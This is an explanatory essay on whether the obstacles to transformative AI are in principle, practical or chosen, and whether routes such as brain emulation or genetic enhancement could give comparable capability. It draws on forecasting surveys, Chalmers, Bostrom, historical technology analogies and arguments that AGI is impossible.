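# Are the obstacles to transformative AI temporary, and could other routes reach comparable capability?

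## Transformative AI, obstacles and routes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and a few doubt that it ever will. Anyone who forecasts several decades ahead has to judge whether people will overcome the current obstacles and, if not, whether something besides ordinary AI research, such as a computer copy of a human brain or the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, could bring a change of the same size.

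### What counts as transformative

The wording goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since changed its name. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) he defined transformative AI as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He conceded that this leaves a lot to judgement and added a longer definition with three alternative conditions, any one of which is enough:

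- AI could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human labour.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself.

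Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one.

Readers tend to picture transformative AI as too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser suspects this is partly because people who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much more modest. To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also larger than the changes in the later waves known as the second and third industrial revolutions.

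*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out a weakness in the definition: even if AI outperformed people in many jobs or made major contributions to science, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Two forecasters could watch the same events and disagree about whether AI had become transformative. Some surveys avoid this problem by using a scale with examples. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used one devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040.

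### AGI, superintelligence and the effect of a definition

Most survey questions are about AI's abilities rather than its impact. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a capable human can do intellectually, but surveys differ in how they make that definition precise. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a high bar, requiring that AGI be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The publication Cybernews set a lower bar when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026)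 reports that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists. This small online poll deserves little weight as a measure of opinion, but it does show how much definitions of AGI can differ.

Superintelligence would be more advanced than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Transformative AI is a looser idea than either. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. Such a system might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

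Forecasts of advanced AI can differ by half a century depending on how it is defined. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, regularly surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its 2024 round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the dates. The researchers' answers give a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance that every occupation is automated is 2098.

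That 56-year gap is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers one explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This fits the question poorly, because AI Impacts defines full automation by whether machines "could be built" to do the work, whether or not employers would use them, though respondents may still have had deployment in mind. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide. The October 2023 round, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also produced a wide gap, with 2,778 researchers giving forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should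 we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers report the figure for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

By autumn 2026, AI systems could already do much of this work. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, described AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that answer email, edit documents and make sales calls reliably enough to be useful, though they still make errors. It also reported that AI had solved mathematical problems open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. Everyday gains vary a lot between users. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 26% of American adults who use AI at work say it cuts the time for at least one task to a quarter or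 less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff.

### Obstacles

Three kinds of obstacle could keep people from building transformative AI. An obstacle in principle is one that no amount of time, money or ingenuity could overcome. A practical obstacle is a shortage of inputs or ideas that people could overcome with time and money. A chosen obstacle is a law, treaty, policy or social refusal that stops people from building transformative AI even though they could.

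The distinction matters because the claim that transformative AI will take much longer than expected needs different support from the claim that it will never happen. Karnofsky separates the two kinds of claim in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He is discussing whether civilization will spread through the galaxy, with advanced AI as the likely accelerator, but the reasoning carries over. His "conservative" doubter holds that today's AI has fundamental limits and that an enormous number of scientific breakthroughs are missing, so the whole process might take 500 years. Those are practical obstacles, however large. His "skeptical" doubter says it will never happen, which needs a stronger reason: that spreading through the galaxy is effectively impossible, that nobody will want it or its opponents will block it, or that humanity will destroy itself first.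 Self-destruction would remove the builders without making the technology less feasible, so it is not quite an obstacle in the sense above, and any argument about the long run needs to mention it separately.

### Five routes

A route is a distinct technical way of reaching a given level of capability. Bostrom's book names five routes to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, lists:

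- Artificial intelligence: programmers build software that is intelligent in its own right, whether they borrow ideas from the brain, work from mathematics or rely on sheer computing power.
- Whole brain emulation: researchers scan a brain in great detail, convert the scans into a model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model on a computer.
- Biological cognition: people improve human brains themselves, through nutrition, drugs, genetic selection or genetic engineering.
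- Brain-computer interfaces: engineers connect a living brain directly to a machine, so that the person can draw on its memory and processing.
- Networks and organizations: people get better at solving problems together, through better institutions, better tools for communication or more minds at work.

Peer review and the patent system belong here because of Bostrom's (2009) view that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops, which he set out in an essay titled *Superintelligence*, before his book of the same name. If so, anything that adds enough brain power could have the effect of transformative AI without being AI. Comparable capability means enough added problem-solving power, by whatever route, to change the world as much as transformative AI would.

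If ordinary AI research stalls, work on another route may restart it. Writing in The Conversation around the time of the book, Bostrom expected that attempts at brain emulation would lead to AI that borrows from the brain before they produced a faithful copy of anyone's. He also expected that cleverer humans would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner.

AI researchers have differed sharply over whether whole brain emulation is a likely route to human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a survey asking which research approaches were most likely to contribute to it. The *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* guide reports that 46% of respondents at AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

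### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting transformative capability eventually can be put in numbered premises, the fifth of which is the conclusion.

1. Nothing rules out human-level machine intelligence in principle.
2. People will overcome the practical obstacles to it.
3. No lasting choice or catastrophe will prevent it.
4. If AI research stalls, another route could still deliver comparable capability.
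5. So transformative capability is likely in the long run.

Bostrom's article in The Conversation gives a short version of the argument. He wrote that the human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and that human-level machines are very likely if science and technology keep progressing. The only exception he allowed was that some other dangerous technology or disaster destroys humanity first. His assumption of continued progress includes premise (2), and he did not separately consider a lasting decision not to build such machines. Anyone who thinks governments could maintain a ban for centuries will therefore find the argument incomplete.

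Premises (1) to (3) are enough to support (5) without (4), and (5) may hold even if (2) fails. Even if AI researchers meet an obstacle that nobody overcomes, the world may change just as much if neuroscientists can emulate a brain or if genetic enhancement produces a generation of much more capable scientists. This is why the alternative routes matter to a long-range forecast, and why Bostrom holds that having several of them makes arrival by some route more likely.

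The alternative routes are less useful if the argument fails for other reasons. A brain emulation is a machine intelligence, so anything that made (1) false would also rule out emulation, leaving only the routes that work through living people. A catastrophe that ended scientific civilization would close every route. A ban on AI might not affect genetic enhancement, or the same public mood might lead to bans on both.

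There is also a gap between "could" in (4) and "likely" in (5). The possibility of another route adds something to the total probability, but how much depends on that route's chances once AI research has stalled. "The long run" also has no date, so a person can accept all five premises and still expect no such capability this century. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom gave some credence to timelines of a couple of decades, many decades and centuries.

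### Probabilities and dates

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The remaining 20% covers both AGI arriving later and AGI never arriving.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The experts' median forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying this by the median 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 without that assumption. The result is rough because the two medians may come from different experts. Premise (4) also concerns a conditional probability, the chance that another route works given that AI has stalled. This may be lower than the route's unconditional chance, since whatever stalled AI could stall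 the other route too.

The median date is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. In the institute's survey, the median date is 2050 only under the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The same experts gave a 75% probability by 2065 under that assumption, or 60% without it. The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. Anyone who puts the total chance of AGI ever arriving below 50% has no median date, even if they think it would arrive early if it came.

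The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If the hazard rate were a constant 2% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that the event had not happened after n years would be 0.98ⁿ. The chance that it had happened would therefore be 18% within ten years, 50% within about 34 and 87% within a hundred.

Temporary and lasting obstacles affect this calculation very differently. If a practical obstacle halves the annual hazard to 1% for the first twenty years, after which it returns to 2%, the median arrival time moves from about 34 years to about 44, and arrival at some point remains almost certain. If the hazard is instead 2% for twenty years and then drops to zero, as it would under a permanent ban, the chance that transformative AI ever arrives is 33%.

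## What it means for an obstacle to be temporary

An obstacle is temporary if something eventually removes it. Forecasters often show only that an obstacle could be removed, then assume it soon will be. How safe that assumption is depends on what would have to change and who could change it.

### A test for each kind

An obstacle in principle is one that would stop even builders with unlimited money, time, talent and permission, because it follows from a law of physics or a mathematical theorem. Nobody can remove such an obstacle, but it may turn out not to exist if the supposed law is false or doesn't apply.

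An obstacle is practical if people who are free to build a technology would fail today but succeed with more resources or knowledge. It goes away when someone supplies what is missing, either more of an input, such as computing power, or a new idea. Scientists, engineers and investors can do this without anyone's consent.

An obstacle is chosen if builders would go ahead as soon as it was repealed. It ends when people reverse the decision behind it, or when someone outside that decision's reach ignores it. It can disappear in a day, but it can also return, which solved technical problems rarely do.

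An obstacle to one method need not be an obstacle to the goal. Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with only a ruler and compass. For a circle of radius 1, this requires a line of length √π. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) explains that nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that ruler and compass can never produce that length. The obstacle is one of principle, but it applies only to those two tools. Greek geometers squared the circle with other curves, and Archimedes placed π between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, which is accurate enough for most practical work.

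In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the same distinction to answer critics who hold that no conventional computer could match human thought. Even if they are right, he argues, engineers might build some other kind of machine. The distinction also affects what forecasters should try to predict. In a 2016 study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser judged that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than particular technical solutions, because the economic incentives for a capability are stronger.

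An obstacle can delay transformative AI or stop it from arriving. If progress slows, the outcome depends on whether it levels off before or after reaching the required capability.

### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers argues that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human, that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this in turn will lead to superintelligence. He expects human-level AI "before long", by which he means within centuries, and each later step to follow within decades. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters".

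A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that a system able to do something will do it if it is motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, so defeaters are either motivational or situational. Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention, for example by legal, financial or military means. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources.

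The definition has to be this narrow. If "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that may get in the way, the conclusion would be close to trivial, as Chalmers points out in his paper. A critic who heard him give the argument as a talk read the phrase that way in a piece for the technology think tank IEET. Under the narrow definition, a lack of human capacity to build AI is not a defeater, so it would make his premise false.

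Chalmers deals with missing capacity separately, under "structural obstacles". Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, which would be an obstacle in principle. Humans may also be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, but this would be a practical obstacle rather than one in principle if genetic enhancement could produce better designers.

Each gain in intelligence may instead lead to a smaller one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains would never total more than about 21%. Progress would never quite cease, but it would in effect stop short of superintelligence. That might not matter for transformative AI, which need not be far above human level.

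He also names "correlation obstacles", in which a self-improving ability such as programming grows but the abilities people care about, such as doing science, do not grow with it. Whether such a gap would be practical or in principle depends on its cause.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block AI research, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first.

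### Speed bumps and accelerators

Two years later, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made two lists in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They were then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. Their four "speed bumps" are an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, in which they include active prevention.

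| Kind of obstacle | Chalmers | Muehlhauser and Salamon | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In principle | A limit on intelligence near the human level | None | Nothing |
| Practical | Shortage of resources | End of Moore's law; depletion of easy discoveries | More inputs, cheaper methods or new ideas |
| Chosen | Disinclination; active prevention | Disinclination, including active prevention | A change of mind, a repeal or a successful evasion |
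| Outside the three kinds | Disasters | Societal collapse | Recovery, if enough people and knowledge survive |

These terms don't fit every case. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. "Speed bump" suggests a delay, but an irreversible collapse or a permanent refusal would stop progress altogether.

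The seven "accelerators" are more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentives, and the advantage of being first. Most of them relieve practical shortages, and one can make up for another. In Muehlhauser and Salamon's example, IBM's Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and by 2003 a program called Deep Junior did so with a hundredth of that. That saving equals six to seven doublings of hardware speed, so an end to Moore's law would not by itself have halted progress in computer chess. Economic incentives and the advantage of being first also weaken chosen obstacles, because those who abstain give up more. None of the seven could remove an obstacle that holds in principle.

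### Four technologies

**Perpetual motion.** A perpetual motion machine would do work forever without a supply of energy. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining proposals for one, along with attempts to square the circle and to trisect an angle. Jacob found that it had received more than three hundred papers on the circle alone since 1686, many of them from people who were sure they had succeeded. The academicians were certain well before physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and before a proof about π showed in 1882 that the circle cannot be squared. The obstacle to perpetual motion is one of principle, and it is permanent. Lifting the Academy's refusal, which looks like a chosen obstacle, would not have produced a machine.

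**Heavier-than-air flight.** The English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, but inventors took another century to find a light enough engine and good enough controls. The obstacle was practical, though some experts thought it closer to permanent. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb published his doubts on 22 October 1903. In the extract reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how a pilot could ever land when only speed keeps the machine from falling. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of his article, reports that he also cited a "law of nature" that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length if a builder enlarges it without changing the design. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight eight weeks later, on 17 December.

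Newcomb's law is correct. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Lift also grows with the square of speed, though, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, and its designer can change the design as well. Newcomb had found an obstacle only to enlarging the same design without flying it faster.

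He was also more careful than this suggests. The website Today in Science History quotes his claim that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" would make a practical flying machine. It also quotes the October article, where he thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that made flight between continents possible. By the test above, he was describing a practical obstacle, a missing discovery. He was wrong that flight needed one, since the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. According to Today in Science History, people had still not grasped the full significance of the Wrights' flight when The Popular Science Monthly ran a survey of aeronautics in March 1904.

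The sun runs on fusion, and the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, so people can release fusion energy. The hard part is building a power station, which must keep the fuel extremely hot and dense for long enough to produce more energy than the plant consumes. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, but gave no date for the lowest budget. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel capsule after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

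More than seventy years after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Governments chose to keep budgets small, but the obstacle was still practical, because engineers could not have built a working plant even with full permission.

Airlines offered supersonic passenger flight on Concorde from 1976 to 2003, then gave it up. In the 1960s, many in the industry expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance travel, and Boeing designed its 747 so that it could serve as a freighter once they did. Instead, Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the US regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. President Trump ordered the ban's repeal in 2025, 52 years later. Repeal lifts an obstacle that people chose to impose, but it doesn't make supersonic flight less expensive. Concorde was free to cross the Atlantic, yet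 it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only two airlines ever bought it.

### Temporary but not soon

We can know that an obstacle is temporary without knowing when it will be overcome. The obstacle to airplane flight was temporary in 1800, a century before it was overcome, and equally temporary in October 1903, when only eight weeks remained. Someone who concluded in 1955 that the obstacles to fusion were practical was right, but would have been wrong to plan on fusion electricity by 2000.

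Suppose, for illustration, that an obstacle has a constant 2% chance of being removed in each year that it remains. It is certain to be removed eventually, but the chance that it survives the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 22%. Now suppose there are three such obstacles. If researchers can work on all of them at once, the chance that at least one remains in 2100 is about 53%. If they can start on each only after removing the one before it, the chance rises to about 82%. In both cases every obstacle is temporary, but a forecaster looking only as far as 2100 should expect at least one to remain.

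A long-range forecast therefore needs to estimate how fast people are overcoming each temporary obstacle, and whether they can work on the obstacles in parallel.

Chalmers offers "within centuries" as a deliberately conservative limit for the arrival of superintelligence, and in 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Prinz (2013) attributes to him a view of this kind that is coherent but that he does not quite hold, namely that superintelligence is likely but will not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people learn to live much longer.

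### How far the dispute is about history

If forecasts depend so much on how fast obstacles give way, then people who agree about today's AI can still disagree about the future because they have different views of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this accounts for most of the dispute. They are political scientists, and they divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view three questions separate the camps, and none of them has an answer that science can prove:

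- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognize it?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

They treat the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems in one field that hold back others. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. As evidence for the gloomier outcomes, they cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort would have to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress constant.

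Their best illustration is a long disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth across the whole history of technology, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees S-curves that rise steeply and then flatten. Kurzweil says they differ only over how long the curves will take to level off. An S-curve looks much like an exponential in its early stages, so the data so far cannot settle the disagreement.

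Fisher and Severini are right about that, but some of their own examples count against the wider claim. Modis and the historian Henry Adams both started from a view of history, yet made predictions that events could refute. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at about 72%, but use in the United States has since reached about 92%. In 1909 Adams predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Critics also argue over the evidence directly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind runaway self-improvement are scientifically implausible.

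Fisher and Severini also ask too much of the transformationalists by requiring them to show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Progress will reach a fixed goal as long as it does not level off first. Someone who expects steady or even slowing progress can therefore consistently expect transformative AI at a later date.

Their argument is strongest for long-range forecasts. Ten years of measurements can support a forecast a few years ahead, but a forecast for 2100 rests mostly on assumptions about how long trends last, and those assumptions depend in large part on a view of history. They are also right that nobody has shown transformative AI to be inevitable, and they warn that believing it is inevitable can help make it so. Governments and companies that think a rival is bound to build it have a reason to race and little reason to hold back, even if they could have chosen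 to.

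## Whether anything rules out human-level AI in principle

The human brain is the main evidence for premise (1), that nothing rules out human-level machine intelligence in principle. Anyone who denies the premise has to explain what a brain has that no machine could have.

### The existence proof

The human brain is an existence proof that the laws of physics allow some arrangements of matter to be generally intelligent. It consists of ordinary matter, and nobody has found anything in it that breaks those laws. Evolution produced it through variation and selection, without a designer or foresight.

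This does not quite establish premise (1). Brains show that living tissue can produce intelligence, but someone might hold that only living tissue can. No known law of physics limits intelligence to cells, but that does not prove that anything else could produce it. The existence of brains also does not show that a digital computer, in particular, could match one. Chalmers's 2010 paper gives two arguments meant to close this gap.

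### Chalmers's emulation and evolution arguments

Chalmers puts his emulation argument, in which "AI" again means AI of at least human level, as follows:

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. He supports (i) by pointing out that every other organ of the body appears to be a machine. For (ii), he argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of those processes would emulate any machine. This argument supports the possibility of emulating the brain much better than it supports the claim that we will be able to do so "before long". Simulating a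 brain particle by particle would take far more computing power than anyone can foresee, so the timing depends on whether a much coarser model would be enough. Premise (iii) is close to true by definition, because an emulation reproduces the brain's approximate behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

Critics disagree with him on different points. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denies (i), because he thinks Gödel's theorem shows that people are more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny (ii), at least for computers. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny (iii), because they hold that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

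Chalmers answers Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus by pointing out that engineers might build something other than a conventional computer. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that those processes are physical. If he is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too.

This reply doesn't work against a dualist in the tradition of Descartes, who thinks that a nonphysical mind affects what the brain does. If nobody can emulate or create that nonphysical part, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this one, but he doesn't call the matter entirely settled.

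His evolution argument is shorter:

- (i) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (ii) If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
- (iii) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Most of the doubt concerns premise (ii). Evolution may have needed a history too complicated to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes (ii) easier to accept, and the remaining opponents have to deny (i) by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, used nonmechanical processes or was extraordinarily lucky.

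Luck is harder to set aside than the other two. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on, say, one planet in ten or one in a trillion. Our own existence therefore tells us little about how easily a blind search finds intelligence. This weakens the claim that human-level AI will arrive "before long", but not the claim that it is possible. Engineers can also study billions of working brains, an advantage evolution lacked.

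### The Gödel argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules can settle every question of arithmetic. For any consistent system F of this kind that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists. That amounts to proving not-G, so F would be inconsistent. F therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true.

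Lucas used this to argue that minds are not machines in a 1959 lecture, published in 1961. A computer that derives theorems by fixed rules corresponds to some system F. Lucas says that for any machine offered as a model of his mind, he can see that its sentence G is true, while the machine can never prove it. He concludes that he is not that machine or any other. Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and proposed quantum processes in the brain as the source of the extra ability.

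Most scholars reject the argument, mainly because it is missing a step. Gödel showed that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove this conditional. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds to think that a short list of textbook axioms is consistent. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician would ever accept might contain millions of rules, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether they were consistent. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Lucas may therefore be a machine that cannot recognize its own sentence G as true.

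*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) tries to apply incompleteness to large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text). It accepts that people face the same limit if their mathematical reasoning is modelled as a finite formal system. In that case, incompleteness gives no reason to rank machines below humans.

Even a sound version of the argument would matter little for transformative AI. It would show that a machine cannot prove one peculiar sentence about itself, and designing a drug or an engine doesn't require that proof.

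### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

A newer argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Saba (2022), in a review that shares their book's title, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that no one will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow. In simplified form, they reason as follows:

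- An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
- The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a demanding sense. Simon (2023), who reviewed their book for *Dialectica*, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses elements over time, and its elements interact in ways that depend on what kind they are. Typically, all four basic physical forces act in it. Averages over its possible states don't predict its path, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic,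 so tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later. The weather and the stock market are familiar examples.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey the laws of physics. They distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Technical impossibility depends on today's technology, physical impossibility follows from laws of nature, and mathematical impossibility would remain however good the data, hardware and programmers became. They claim that AGI is mathematically impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They think getting around the problem would take discoveries more far-reaching than calculus. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a second edition and also applied it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

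A claim of mathematical impossibility needs a proof, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds none in the book. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, notes that Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems fail the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open types nobody has thought of. He also quotes the complex-systems textbook they rely on, which describes such systems as algorithmic. On his reading, they have found only a practical obstacle. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because a law of physics forbids perpetual motion by any method, while their argument covers only known types of model.

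Their requirement of accurate prediction is also too strict. Simon distinguishes copying a particular hurricane closely enough to predict where it will reach land from building a model that behaves as hurricanes in general do. Meteorologists can build the general model even where they can't predict a particular hurricane's landfall. Similarly, uploading a particular person might require a model that predicts that person, but building an AGI requires only some system with human-level intelligence. The book's argument, if sound, therefore counts mainly against uploading.

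Landgrebe and Smith might reply that intelligence means coping with a complex world, which requires accurate models of it. Simon answers that people handle hurricanes and market crashes with rough, often faulty approximations, and that computer models are among their best tools for hurricanes. If approximations are enough for coping, machines can use them too. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and nobody should demand it of an AGI. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which Landgrebe and Smith want to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard human drivers have never met.

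Simon takes seriously the fallback argument that human intelligence may depend on the brain's complexity in some way that software lacks. But he doubts that software must lack such complexity, because neural networks change their own parameters during training, get stuck in local solutions and can behave almost chaotically. He adds that engineers could use neural organoids, which are small, programmable assemblies of living nerve cells.

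The premise that emulation is the only way has become harder to defend since the first edition. By 2026, software that did not emulate a brain had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These systems fall short of AGI as Landgrebe and Smith define it, but they show how much intellectual work software can do without a predictive model of the human nervous system.

### Learning human behaviour from data

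A different impossibility claim does come with a proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm could reproduce it. But they argue that nobody could find that algorithm by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it. The situation is a string of up to *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. From the samples, Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

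Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours were human-like, it would be 1%. The program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny but cannot shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier than real engineering. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Dr. Ingenia can sample without bias. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and needs only a non-negligible chance of success. The main restriction on the programs is that she must choose from a class rich enough to include simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent.

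The proof shows that a fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. That problem starts with pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit, and the task is to tell which of two cases holds. Either some short, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and one of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could feed it the pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. A score clearly above chance would indicate the first case, and a score near chance the second. Her method would then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

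A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows out of all proportion to its size. For example, if the size *n* is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second some 40,000 years. The result also depends on the unproven conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that problems in this class (called NP-hard) have no fast solution.

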